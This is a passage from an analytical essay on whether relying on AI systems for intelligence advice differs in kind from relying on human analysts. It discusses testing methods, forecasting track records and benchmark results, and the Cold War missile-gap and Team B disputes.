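The main objection to the continuity view builds on the difference between claims the leader cannot verify and claims nobody can verify. The phrase "leaders cannot verify it" blurs the two, and only the first description is plainly true of both the old estimates and AI advice.

Suppose the president could not check the analyst's reasoning about the missile test, but ten other people could: colleagues, a reviewer, and specialists at an agency that disagreed. If each had a 20% chance of noticing a particular flaw, independently of the others, there would be an 89% chance that at least one would notice it. In trusting the analyst, the president was partly trusting these ten people. If an AI system writes the estimate and nobody can check its reasoning, the president is no less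 able to check it than before, but loses the protection the ten people provided.

Defenders of the continuity view reply that a leader in a crisis gains little from checks that others could make in principle. If the president has to decide tonight, it does not help that ten specialists could have gone through the estimate in three weeks. Some of them would lack clearance for the source, and nobody would have asked the rest. Deeks's description of the outer box supports this reply, since even insiders often cannot see what the next office is doing.

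The reply is persuasive about that one night, but checks made at other times still protect the president. Someone may have compared the ministry official's earlier reports with what happened, or found a recurring weakness in the analyst's papers and corrected it. An analyst who knows a colleague might open the file has a reason to be careful even if no one does, much as Deeks hopes officials will prepare for questions from Congress. And most intelligence questions, like the original one about missiles over the next six months, are not crises.

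The argument that AI creates a new kind of dependence is open to a similar charge. Erskine and Miller discuss promises by nuclear-armed states to keep a human "in the loop", meaning that no weapon is used unless a person decides to use it. They fear that leaders could endorse outputs that they "can neither understand nor effectively audit", and they cite the view that no single human can understand and oversee a complex AI system. But no single human could oversee a seventeen-agency estimate either, so to show that the dependence is new, they would need the stronger claim that no group of people could understand and oversee such a system. Their argument is also partly a forecast. They call the spread of AI into decisions about going to war speculative, though they think it is imminent.

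### What would count as a difference in kind

At a panel on Deeks's book in September 2025, the law professor Martin Lederman questioned whether AI, if generally accurate, differs in kind from the secret techniques that agencies already use. Law Weekly's *Panel Discusses Professor Deeks's New Book, The Double Black Box* reports his question but no answer. The six checks provide the test needed to answer it.

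Whether AI advice creates a new kind of dependence turns on what a reviewer could check if she had every clearance, any training a person can acquire, and as much time as she wanted. The dependence is new if she could make some check on an analyst's judgment that she could not make on the AI's, and no other check would work as well. If she could check both, and the AI's advice only took longer, the difference is one of degree. Codebreaking belongs to the old kind of dependence because another codebreaker can follow how the agency broke a cipher, even if a president cannot.

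Speed fails this test because the reviewer has all the time she wants. The complaint about speed concerns deadlines, though, and if a deadline is short enough, nobody can finish even the quickest check. Deeks's example of autonomous cyber operations may reach that point, if two states' systems attack each other before any official knows, but in that case nobody is advising a leader. A leader who has time to read advice has time to ask at least one question about it. Speed therefore reduces the checks on advice, sometimes severely, but does not eliminate them.

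Volume is also a matter of degree, at least at first. At three minutes each, one person would need 500 hours to read ten thousand reports, and 25 people could do it in half a week. A million reports would take the same 25 people about a year. The reviewer can also read only the reports the system cites, which works if a few of them are enough to support the conclusion. If the conclusion depends on a faint pattern across all million reports, rereading them may not reveal it, and the problem becomes one of reasoning rather than volume.

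When advisers share a model, their opinions become less independent. If three advisers are each wrong one time in five, and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together only once in 125 times. If all three pass on the answer of a single model with the same error rate, they will be wrong together one time in five, and the president will see what looks like agreement. Erskine and Miller instead expect the 18 organisations of the US intelligence community to build their own systems and send up rival assessments. Those systems could still share errors if they were built on the same commercial model. But human analysts also share teachers, sources and assumptions, so the difference is one of degree, though a serious one. An agency can avoid the problem by getting its second opinion from another model or from a human team.

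Of the three, only uninspectable reasoning could pass the test. It passes only if nobody can follow the AI's reasoning, somebody was able to follow the analyst's, and no other check is as good.

In the podcast, Rozenshtein challenged the second of these with a version of the double-standard charge, arguing that people misreport their own reasons too. Deeks answered that Congress can call in the treasury secretary and keep asking questions until it gets closer to the truth, which might be harder to do with an AI system. She sensibly added "Maybe", since anyone can question a language model for as long as they like. The difference depends on whether the model's answers carry information about how it reached its conclusion, and whether an analyst's answers carry more. Experiments on people and on models can help to settle this.

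People who hold this view also disagree about whether AI reasoning will always be impossible to follow. Kissinger and his co-authors left open whether anyone would discover how it works. As Deeks understood it, making a system more explainable tends to make it less effective. If so, an agency that relied on a system it couldn't inspect would be doing so by choice, since it could have accepted a weaker one that its reviewers understood.

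The antibiotic example is relevant to the last condition. The scientists could not explain the drug, but a laboratory can test it on bacteria repeatedly. The president cannot run repeated trials of next spring's missile launch in advance. The nearest substitute is the system's record on earlier questions, and its value depends on how closely those questions resembled this one.

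## The case that AI advice can be tested better than human advice

An agency can give an AI system the same missile file a thousand times in one night, changing one thing in the file between runs, and the system will treat the file as new each time. The agency cannot do this with its own analysts, because they remember the file. On the testability view, being able to test the system this way matters more than being able to follow its reasoning, so a president could have better grounds for relying on a machine that nobody fully understands than on an analyst who can explain her reasoning.

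An agency can learn what a judgment depends on by altering the file. It would also want to check how often past judgments came true, because a judgment can depend on all the right reports and still be wrong.

### Removing one informant from the file

Suppose the missile file holds 40 reports, six of them from the official in the defence ministry. A tester gives the whole file to the system 1,000 times and asks for the probability of a missile test within six months. The answers vary, because the software picks among several probable words, but they average 72%. The tester then deletes the official's six reports and asks another 1,000 times, and the average falls to 41% (the numbers are made up). On the Directive 203 scale, the judgment drops from "likely" to "unlikely", so the reviewer knows which source to look into first.

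The tester has to check that the drop is not just variation between runs. If single answers typically fall about 15 points from the average, an average of 1,000 answers has a standard error, or typical sampling error, of about half a point. A drop of 31 points is then far too large to be chance. With only four runs on each file, the standard error of each average would be 7.5 points, and the tester could easily miss a drop of 10.

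The tester can also reverse a fact, for instance by changing a report so that the vehicles left the launch site within a week. That should lower the estimate, because it makes a routine exercise more likely. Other changes, such as a new layout for the intercepts, should have no effect. If the estimate moves when only the layout changes, the tester has found a flaw that no colleague would have guessed, without looking inside the system. Finding flaws this way partly answers the worry that people have too little experience of how machines go wrong.

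The method has limits even when the tester has plenty of computing power. Another agency's report may repeat what the official said without identifying him, so deleting his six reports would leave some of his claims in the file. If two informants tell the same story, removing either one may change nothing, although removing both would overturn the judgment. Forty reports make 780 pairs and about a trillion combinations of all sizes, so the tester has to guess which groups matter. The method also doesn't show whether a source is honest. In 2002 it would have been useful to know how much depended on the informant known as Curveball, but someone would still have had to find out whether he was telling the truth.

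If a reviewer asks an analyst to disregard the official, she cannot forget him and can only say what she thinks she would have concluded. An agency could give the full file to 20 analysts and the reduced file to 20 others, and such experiments do work on people. *Judging political judgment* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2014) describes a large forecasting tournament, sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, that used randomised experiments to test the effects of training, teamwork and accountability. But such an experiment measures groups rather than the analyst who wrote the estimate, and few agencies have 40 specialists on one country.

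Agencies have also neglected tests they could have run. Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, argue that agencies relied on the "common sense" of prestigious insiders instead of systematic research into whether the techniques taught to analysts work. Some of the apparent advantage of AI systems therefore comes from how little anyone has tested people.

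### Specific instructions and permanent records

The legal and economic case for examining algorithms has centered on discrimination. *Algorithms as discrimination detectors* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2020) argues that algorithms require far more specificity than human decision-making usually allows, which lets people probe a decision in additional ways. An employer can give a rejected applicant any number of reasons, and nobody can rerun the interview, but if an algorithm screened the application, an investigator can resubmit it with only the applicant's sex changed.

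In an earlier paper, *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms* (2019), Kleinberg and colleagues warned that such benefits depend on appropriate requirements. An agency that rented a model without the right to keep old versions or record its inputs would get few of these benefits. The argument also fits a language model less well than a hiring algorithm. The designer of a hiring algorithm has to specify which outcome it predicts and from what data, whereas nobody has specified how a language model should weigh fuel deliveries against vehicle counts. A tester can alter the inputs to either one, but has fewer explicit design choices to examine in a language model.

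Software can log every document a system retrieved, the instructions it received, the model version and all the text it produced. System builders writing in The Cipher Brief add that an agency should store each judgment as it was made and never revise it, so that any later score applies to the original, not one softened by hindsight. When a judgment proves wrong, they want to trace the error to a particular weighting of the evidence. They grant that this measures accuracy without necessarily improving it, and that they have yet to demonstrate it over a long track record.

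However, the judgments in their log came from human analysts, so human advice can have the advantage of logging too. A log of a language model's computations also doesn't show the model's reasons, which interpretability researchers are trying to find.

In The Cipher Brief's *What AI Can - and Can't - Do for US Intelligence* (2023), former analysts of pre-war Iraq called opening "our brain's black box" one of AI's most exciting prospects. They wanted tools that would show how analysts weigh the parts of an argument, track how their thinking changes, and expose "layering", in which one assessment builds on another without carrying over its caveats. If such tools worked, human advice would become easier to test too.

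The same writers warned that AI cannot ensure that people ask it the right question. They thought the 2002 estimate might have been more nuanced if the question had been how confident the agencies were that Iraq had banned weapons, instead of what evidence there was for them. A tester can put both questions to an AI system within minutes and compare the answers, but only after somebody has thought to ask about confidence.

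### Reliability as a reason for trust

In 2021 Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma defended trust in medical AI using a view called computational reliabilism. On this view, a doctor can be justified in believing an opaque algorithm's output without knowing how the algorithm reached it, if there is good evidence that the algorithm gives trustworthy results most of the time. That evidence can include tests of the software and its history of successes and failures.

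This would mean that a president could rely on a system with a good enough record without following its reasoning. But Durán and Jongsma added that a reliable result justifies a belief and does not by itself justify acting on it. A president with good reason to expect a missile test still has to decide whether to protest, negotiate or do nothing.

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, adopts a distinction that further limits the argument. Trust in performance concerns whether a system is capable and reliable, while moral trust concerns whether it is sincere and ethical. His example is a targeting system that reliably finds and hits enemy vehicles without ever checking whether civilians are nearby. A record of hits would support trust in the system's performance but would not show whether it checks for civilians, which a commander urgently needs to know.

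Reliability also depends on how one groups the questions. A system might be right 95% of the time about exchange rates, 85% about elections and 60% about weapons tests, and a president asking about a weapons test needs the last figure. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and it affects human advisers too. An experienced analyst who cannot fully explain her intuition may deserve trust because she is usually right, but her accuracy may also vary with the kind of question. To prefer the AI system for its reliability, a leader would need to know how both the system and the analyst have performed on questions like the present one.

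### The records of analysts and machines

The best-known study of analysts' accuracy is *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014), for which Mandel and Barnes collected about six years of reports by 15 Canadian government analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa. The internal versions of the reports included numerical probabilities for the forecasts. In one forecast, the analysts gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide on an offensive war in the next six months. Experts from outside the analysts' division then recorded what had happened.

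Of 1,514 forecasts, 94% were on the right side of 50%. Mandel and Barnes also calculated the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The analysts averaged 0.074. Their calibration, the match between their stated probabilities and how often the events happened, was good, but they were underconfident, especially on harder and more important questions. Mandel and Barnes worked out corrections that changed a stated 75% to 90%, for example, and together cut the typical calibration error from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6.

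In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), Mandel and Barnes translated words such as "likely" into numbers for another 2,013 forecasts and again found good calibration with some underconfidence. So the fifth check, comparing past advice with outcomes, works on human analysts, and the claim in The Cipher Brief that AI makes analytic accuracy measurable "for the first time in history" is wrong. However, Mandel and Irwin report in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (2021) that most intelligence organisations do not track, and so do not know, how accurate their forecasts are.

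There are still reasons to discount the Canadian result somewhat. The main analysis covered 1,514 forecasts out of 3,881 judgments, which left out 61%. A quarter of all the judgments were explanations, such as why a government had acted as it did, and 15% were conditional. Others were too vague to score. Tetlock and Mellers objected that 96% of the forecasts looked less than a year ahead, and that the analysts could answer many of the questions almost perfectly. They pointed out that a forecaster gets a better Brier score for predicting the weather in Phoenix than in St. Louis, because Phoenix weather varies less.

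AI systems' forecasting records have improved quickly. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares them with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The benchmark's 2025 update, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, gave the best model a Brier score of 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081 (lower is better). By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets and similar platforms, which often concern one-off events.

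The human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024, and the Institute adjusts for the difference statistically. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems have been compared with a fixed set of past human results. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but the Institute itself acknowledges that the adjustment grows less reliable over time and planned a new human round for the autumn of 2026.

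A different problem is that ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price on its market questions, as the pseudonymous Dominus (2026) notes in *The Copier Line*. Of the forecasters with enough results to test, 442 did worse than that price, and none beat it once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. A program that copied the price would have done about as well as the best of them. There is unlikely to be a market on the contents of a classified missile file, so the president's system would have no price to start from.

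The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the problem of the old baseline by having people and AI systems answer the same new questions. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of its professional forecasters beat a team of the best bots by 20 points per question on the platform's scale. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the lead fell to 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 in the summer. The summer difference was far from statistically significant, although four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot. On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. However, the people who enter the Cup are not necessarily the best forecasters in the world, as the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* notes.

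Expert human forecasters have therefore lost most or all of their lead on short-range public questions, but this does not show that AI systems now match intelligence analysts. The Canadian analysts' score of 0.074 and the best model's score of 0.101 on ForecastBench in 2025 came from different questions, so comparing them shows very little. The tournaments also ask about events that anyone can look up, while an analyst's advantage may come from reports that nobody else has. Agencies could compare the two by giving analysts and an AI system the same secret file. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that Mantic, a forecasting start-up, has already worked for the British government.

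### How many forecasts a record needs

Suppose a president's staff know how 20 forecasts by each of two advisers turned out. One adviser was right 80% of the time and the other 90%. The standard error of a hit rate *p* over *n* independent forecasts is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*.

| Forecasts with known outcomes | Standard error at 80% | Standard error at 90% | Standard error of the difference |
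|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.9 points | 6.7 points | 11.2 points |
| 200 | 2.8 points | 2.1 points | 3.5 points |

With 20 forecasts, the 10-point gap is smaller than its standard error, so the staff cannot tell the two advisers apart. An adviser whose true rate is 80% will get at least 18 out of 20 right about one time in five. With 200 forecasts, the same gap is nearly three times its standard error and is unlikely to be luck.

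The 15 Canadian analysts averaged about 100 scored forecasts each over the whole study. An AI system can make 200 forecasts in an afternoon, but they can't be scored until the outcomes are known, so it can build a usable record much faster than an analyst only if there are enough short-range questions. ForecastBench publishes preliminary rankings once 225 of a system's dataset questions have known outcomes, which typically takes about ten days. These questions come from sources such as economic statistics and share prices, and leaders in a crisis rarely need to predict next week's share price.

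The formula also assumes that the forecasts are independent. If 50 of the 200 concern the same government and it falls, many of them may be wrong together, so the record contains less information than 200 independent forecasts would.

Close contests need even more data. The figures Wilson reports for summer 2026 imply a standard error of about 3 points for the difference between people and bots, so the result is compatible with a true lead of 5 points for either side. The tournament was too small to separate the teams, so its finding of "no significant difference" does not show that they were equal.

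Developers can test a system on past questions instead of waiting for new ones to resolve. They wipe its memory, give it a snapshot of the information available at the time and change its instructions to see how its prediction would have changed. Hindustan Times says no human forecaster can do this. But the system may have learned the outcome in training. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of research by Metaculus and others, cites a study that found a 52% gap in Brier scores when models were only told to pretend they did not know the outcome. Search results can also leak later news. For these reasons, the synthesis treats claims of superhuman accuracy on past questions with suspicion, though it notes that some developers who enforced strict cut-off dates later did well on new questions.

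### What ordinary questions show about crises

If only five of 1,000 forecasting questions ended in a surprise, such as an invasion or a coup, a system that always predicted no change would be right 99.5% of the time but miss the five events the president most needed to know about. A system that predicted four of the five would have a hit rate of 80% for crises, but with so few cases the standard error would be 18 percentage points. The next crisis may also have little in common with those five.

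Tetlock and Mellers wrote that human analysts whose only error was missing World War III should not expect public acclaim. A near miss can also count as a success in a forecaster's record. A forecaster who calls a fatal clash between Chinese and Japanese forces very unlikely scores well if none occurs, even if the only reason is that a junior officer held his fire.

*Myth of the AI Oracle* (Brenner, 2026) gives a historical reason to doubt that skill in ordinary cases extends to unprecedented ones. Before the Cuban missile crisis, the United States went 38 days without U-2 flights over the island. Without photographs, CIA analysts reasoned that the Soviet Union had never done anything like placing offensive missiles there, and wrongly concluded that it had not done so. Brenner, a former head of US counterintelligence policy, thinks a system trained only on historical data would tend to make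 the same error.

Human analysts made that error, so the example is no reason to prefer analysts to machines, but it does suggest a way to test an AI system before a crisis. A tester could take an invented file, remove all the photographs from the last 38 days, and see whether the system becomes less certain that there are no missiles. If it doesn't, the tester has found the weakness. A test like this can show that a system responds sensibly to missing evidence, but not that its probabilities are right.

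An adviser's record on ordinary questions is probably most useful for ruling that adviser out. A system that misreads sources about elections will probably misread sources about missiles too. A good record is weaker evidence, because success on ordinary questions often comes from knowing how frequently similar things have happened, and that knowledge helps least when there are few precedents.

Decisions in a crisis also tend to depend on conditional questions, such as whether the foreign government will carry out its test if the president imposes sanctions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Newer systems may have improved, and the Institute is working on a better measure. But if the president decides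 against sanctions, nobody will observe what sanctions would have led to, so that forecast can never count toward anyone's track record.

### Varying answers, new models and the person who runs the test

A system that answers 72% on average might give 55% or 85% on a single run, and critics can ask which of these is its judgment. The usual remedy is to combine several runs. Metaculus, for example, averages five forecasts for each answer from its baseline bots. Analysts presumably vary too, depending on what they read last or how tired they are, but nobody can measure this by asking the same person again with no memory of the first answer. Variation is therefore a smaller problem for the testability view than it first appears, provided that the president receives the averaged answer that the testers examined and not a single run from a chatbot. Agreement between runs is not evidence that an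 answer is correct, though, because a system can make the same mistake in every run.

Replacing models is more damaging. A record applies to a particular model with particular instructions and sources, and by the time 200 questions about the next six months have been settled, the developer may have released a successor. If the agency keeps the old model, its forecasts may also become less accurate. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a benchmark in which performance on true-or-false questions fell by 21.5% over four years as the models' training data aged. If the agency adopts the new model, it can rerun the old questions, but a model trained later is more likely to have learned the answers. The agency could test both models on the same new questions before switching, if it accepts being a few months behind. Analysts also retire and change posts, but a developer can replace a model overnight and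 keep the same name.

An engineer runs these tests for the president, choosing the questions, deleting the reports and calculating the scores, so the president has to trust the engineer to trust the system. Hardwig would recognise this as one more link in the chain of trust. The president has less reason to trust the engineer's results if the engineer works for the company that sells the system, and more reason if several teams with the necessary clearances can repeat the test and get the same result. Those teams can repeat a test more easily than they could repeat an analyst's twenty years of study.

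Some of the results would also be easy for a president to use. A president needs no training to understand that the estimate falls from 72% to 41% without the official in the defence ministry, or to ask what happens without the satellite photographs as well. But the president cannot easily tell whether the engineer overlooked the change to the file that would have mattered most.

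## What could be checked in the missile gap and Team B disputes

Two Cold War disputes over Soviet weapons are a good test of how far people could check intelligence judgments before machines wrote any. Between 1957 and 1961, American agencies greatly overestimated how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union would deploy, and experts who reexamined the evidence could not establish the true number. In 1976, the CIA let a panel of outsiders, known as Team B, examine the evidence behind its estimates of Soviet nuclear forces. The panel reached a more alarming conclusion than the agencies had, and people still disagree about whether it was right.

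### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet news agency announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and that autumn the Soviet Union put the first two artificial satellites into orbit. In December the US agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs ready for use sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961. Howard Stoertz, a CIA official whose 1968 review appears in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), called this the greatest overestimate of the period. The "missile gap" was the Soviet lead that many Americans then feared. Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, explain that this feared gap came from comparing the number of ICBMs the United States planned to build with the number it expected the Soviet Union to have.

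The agencies cut their figures over the next four years. The table gives their estimates of Soviet ICBM launchers for mid-1961. However, the 1957 figure counts missiles rather than launchers, and the main figure from September 1961 is for that month. Most of the numbers come from *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 2011), an official CIA history written in the 1970s. The August 1960 numbers come from *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

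| Estimate issued | Main estimate | Air Force | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500 | – | – |
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | low end of the main range |
| August 1960 | 150 | 200 | 50 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | at least 120 | "a few" |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | about 50 | – |
| Actual number, from later analysis | 4 | | |

When the agencies made the February 1960 estimate, none of them had identified an ICBM launch site in the field. They worked from production instead, assuming that one factory was making ICBMs for the low figure and two for the high figure. The Air Force accepted that the Soviet Union was not running a crash programme, but thought its leaders wanted decisive military superiority over the United States and would keep building until they had it. The other agencies thought the Soviet leaders would settle for less.

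Parkinson and Potter count 36 dissenting footnotes in the August 1960 estimate and observe that these supported the services' short-term interests. The Air Force, whose bombers and missiles would have to meet the threat, gave the highest estimate of it. The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, gave the lowest. A president could have discounted all three estimates because of these interests, but those of the Army and Navy were much nearer the truth.

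The dissents also did not show the president how uncertain the agencies should have been. Someone who read every opinion in the August 1960 estimate would have expected between 50 and 200 launchers by mid-1961, but there were four. Agencies also entered written dissents in the 2002 estimate on Iraq. Such dissents show a leader that experts disagree, but the correct answer can still lie outside the range of their views.

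### What the U-2 showed Eisenhower

The U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, began flying over the Soviet Union in July 1956. Gresham recounts in a popular history that its photographs soon ended an earlier scare about a "bomber gap". By early 1960 the planes had photographed the missile test range at Tyuratam but no deployed launch site that analysts could confirm. This gave President Eisenhower a reason to doubt the missile gap but did not disprove it, because the U-2 had not covered large areas of the country.

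Eisenhower could not easily publish even this much. Releasing the photographs would have meant admitting to flights that violated Soviet airspace, and would have helped the Soviet Union work out what the cameras could see. On 1 May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 before it could photograph two of its main targets, suspected ICBM complexes at Plesetsk and Yur'ya, and captured its pilot, Francis Gary Powers. Flights over the Soviet Union then stopped.

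Meanwhile Senator John F. Kennedy was running for president on the issue. According to Shmoop's *Science & Technology in Cold War*, a study guide, he told an audience in Florida in 1960 that the Soviet Union would soon be outproducing the United States in missiles by two or three to one. Voters could not check this. The intelligence agencies were also secretly forecasting a large Soviet force, so Kennedy was not simply contradicting them. Stoertz wrote that both critics and defenders of the administration used the estimates' conclusions in public.

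Senators were able to question the adviser directly in January 1960, when Allen Dulles, the Director of Central Intelligence, testified in secret before two Senate bodies, both chaired by Lyndon Johnson. Johnson asked why the agencies had changed the "yardstick" for the threat. A week earlier the defence secretary had explained that they now estimated what the Soviet Union intended to do rather than what it could do. Johnson's question was sensible, because changing the basis of an estimate is an easy way to get a more convenient answer. Dulles replied that the agencies had more evidence than before and that it pointed to an orderly test programme. The senators were not persuaded. They suspected that the new figures were too low, when in fact they were far too high, so the questioning put pressure on the agencies to raise figures that needed to come down.

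### Searching the same evidence again

Dulles was angry about the hearing and ordered the agencies to re-examine everything they had on Soviet deployment. Roland Inlow, who ran the CIA's missile branch, had told him that only ten or twelve full-time analysts were working on the problem. Inlow also thought that doubling or tripling the effort would probably not speed up progress much in the next year or two.

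Part of the dispute concerned a list of suspected launch sites that the Air Force had kept largely to itself. The chairman of the agencies' joint missile committee, an Air Force colonel, had to formally request the evidence before his own service would hand it over. Stoertz later wrote that the agencies shared all their evidence, but in this case one of them did so only under pressure. By April 1960 a working group had gone through about 95 locations. It confirmed the test range at Tyuratam. Of the other locations, it rated none as probable and four as possible, could not reach a view on twelve, and considered the rest doubtful or ruled them out.

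CIA analysts and the Air Force drew opposite conclusions from this. The analysts asked American contractors what it took to deploy US missiles, and calculated that a large Soviet force would need up to 500,000 construction workers. They could not explain why nobody had seen signs of such an effort. The Air Force argued that American intelligence was missing the evidence.

An empty search is stronger evidence when it has covered more of the ground. The February 1960 estimate forecast 35 launchers in the field by that summer. If each site had eight launchers, as later turned out to be typical, that meant about four sites. Suppose the U-2 had photographed a tenth of the area where sites were likely, and the sites were scattered at random (both assumptions are only for illustration). The chance of missing all four would then be 0.9⁴, or 66%, so an empty search would be only weak evidence against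 the estimate.

By September 1961, satellites and other sources had given the agencies good coverage of more than half the area where missile sites were likely to be. The February 1960 estimate implied at least 17 sites by then. With half the area covered, the chance of missing all of them is 0.5¹⁷, or about 1 in 130,000.

The estimators in 1960 were therefore right not to treat the absence of evidence as proof that there were no missiles. Their mistake was to infer from continued testing of the SS-6, the first Soviet ICBM, that the Soviet Union would deploy it widely. Parkinson and Potter point out that these tests were the strongest evidence anyone had.

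A CIA task force of about 30 analysts worked on the problem from April 1960. In October its chief reported that they had made no major breakthrough and could not yet foresee one. In a draft briefing note from February 1961, Sherman Kent admitted that the evidence on deployment was so fragmentary that the agencies would have preferred not to give numbers. They gave numbers anyway because the ICBM was too great a threat to leave out.

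### New evidence

In August 1960 a satellite from the secret Corona programme returned the first usable photographs of the Soviet Union from space. They were less sharp than the U-2's but covered far more ground. The next successful mission, in December, photographed an ICBM site for the first time. By September 1961 analysts had positively identified three ICBM complexes, all still under construction.

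Human sources and test monitoring helped explain why there were so few Soviet ICBMs. In October 1960 a new type of missile exploded at Tyuratam and killed or injured hundreds of people. Analysts slowly worked out what had happened, partly from unusual flights into the area, and realised that the Soviet Union was already developing a successor to the SS-6. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, told his case officers that the missile gap was a hoax and that the ICBM force hardly existed. His word alone would not have settled the matter, but it fitted what analysts were learning about the SS-6. The missile could not stay fuelled for long and needed enormous support facilities. The agencies concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few SS-6s and wait for a smaller missile.

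Even so, the June 1961 estimate still gave 50 to 100 launchers. A memorandum from early September, published by the Office of the Historian at the State Department, called that "probably too high". On 21 September the agencies cut the figure to 10 to 25, for reasons set out in the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), the declassified text of the estimate. The Air Force disagreed and estimated about 50, partly because it took the Soviet Union's aggressive foreign policy as a sign of a substantial ICBM force. Khrushchev's boasts were meant to encourage that inference.

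The new estimate still overstated the number of launchers at the time, but its forecast was good. The agencies expected 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963, and the actual number was 91. The Air Force expected about 250. In February 1960 the main forecast for the same date had been 350 to 450.

The error that began with the estimate of 500 took three years and nine months to correct, and the launcher forecasts of February 1960 took 19 months. By then Kennedy had replaced Eisenhower as president. The check that worked was seeing the evidence, which was possible only after engineers had built a way to collect it.

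Nobody could count the Soviet launchers, so comparing past forecasts of them with outcomes could not have exposed the error earlier. The agencies could observe test flights, however, and there the comparison worked. In November 1958 a panel of missile experts expected 20 to 30 more Soviet test flights by the following July, but when it met again in August 1959 there had been only 15. The panel concluded that the programme was moving at a deliberate pace, and the agencies stopped believing in a crash programme.

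The Navy and the Army had come closest on the number of launchers. But in September 1961 the Navy also argued that the evidence as a whole pointed against any ICBM deployment at Plesetsk, and in 1962 a satellite mission firmly identified the site as an SS-6 complex. A president who had learned to trust the Navy's launcher totals would have had no reason to expect this mistake.

### A second opinion on the same evidence

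After 1961, satellites let the agencies keep an accurate count of Soviet ICBM launchers, but they still had to judge how many more the Soviet Union would build and why. Several people thought the agencies had become too optimistic, including Senator Malcolm Wallop. In his separate views in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), he complained that the agencies had first predicted that the Soviet Union would not try to build as many missiles as the United States, then that it was unlikely to exceed the American number by much, and then that it would not seek decisive superiority.

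The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outsiders who advised the president on intelligence, shared this view. In August 1975 its chairman proposed to President Ford that a separate group analyse the same evidence in competition with the agencies. William Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence, suggested that the board first examine one of the existing estimates. The board did so, found weaknesses, and repeated the proposal in April 1976. Colby's successor, George Bush, agreed.

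Two of the three outside panels dealt with technical questions, one with Soviet air defences against low-flying aircraft and the other with the accuracy of Soviet missiles. The third dealt with Soviet objectives, and "Team B" usually refers to this panel alone. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led it, and its members and advisers included Paul Nitze, Paul Wolfowitz and retired generals.

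*Soviet Strategic Objectives* (CIA, 1976), the released text of the report by Pipes's panel, states that the organisers deliberately chose members with a "more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies had. The members had at most twelve weeks, which they admitted was not enough. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan described their access to the agencies' material as full, though it may not have been complete on every subject. On anti-submarine warfare, the panel called for a review of a mass of evidence, much of which the Navy strictly controlled.

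The panel mainly accused the agencies of "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans would. It said the agencies relied too much on data from satellites and other technical sources, which cannot show what a weapon is for, and neglected Soviet writing on strategy. The panel concluded that Soviet leaders believed they could fight and win a nuclear war, and that the threat might peak in the early 1980s.

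Some of this criticism was fair. A photograph of a missile does not show whether its owner wants to deter an attack or launch one, so the agencies had to rely on assumptions about Soviet thinking, but so did the panel. One would expect the Soviet Union's civil defence, hardened command posts and large missile forces whether its leaders planned to win a nuclear war or feared they might have to survive one.

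### How the panel's claims held up

One claim concerned the Backfire, a new Soviet bomber. The agencies disagreed about its range, and the CIA thought it was mainly for use against Europe and China. The panel replied that range mattered little because the plane could refuel in the air. The Soviet Union then had a little over 20 in service, but the panel expected "perhaps 500 aircraft off the line by early 1984". The panel argued that this many Backfires, together with another new attack aircraft, would be more than the Soviet Union needed for targets near its borders, which suggested that it meant to use some of them against the United States.

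Anne Cahn, a former arms control official who wrote a history of the exercise, later put the number of Backfires in 1984 at 235. A count of aircraft in service is not quite the same as a count of aircraft built, but the difference is unlikely to explain a shortfall of more than half. The shortfall also weakens the panel's inference about intentions, which relied partly on its uncertain forecast of numbers.

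The panel's argument about submarines has a more basic flaw. The agencies had said that the Soviet Union had little chance of learning to detect and track American missile submarines in the open ocean within ten years. The panel pointed out that the Soviet Union had spent heavily on research into new detection methods. It found it hard to understand why no system had appeared, and suggested that the Soviet Union might already have deployed one.

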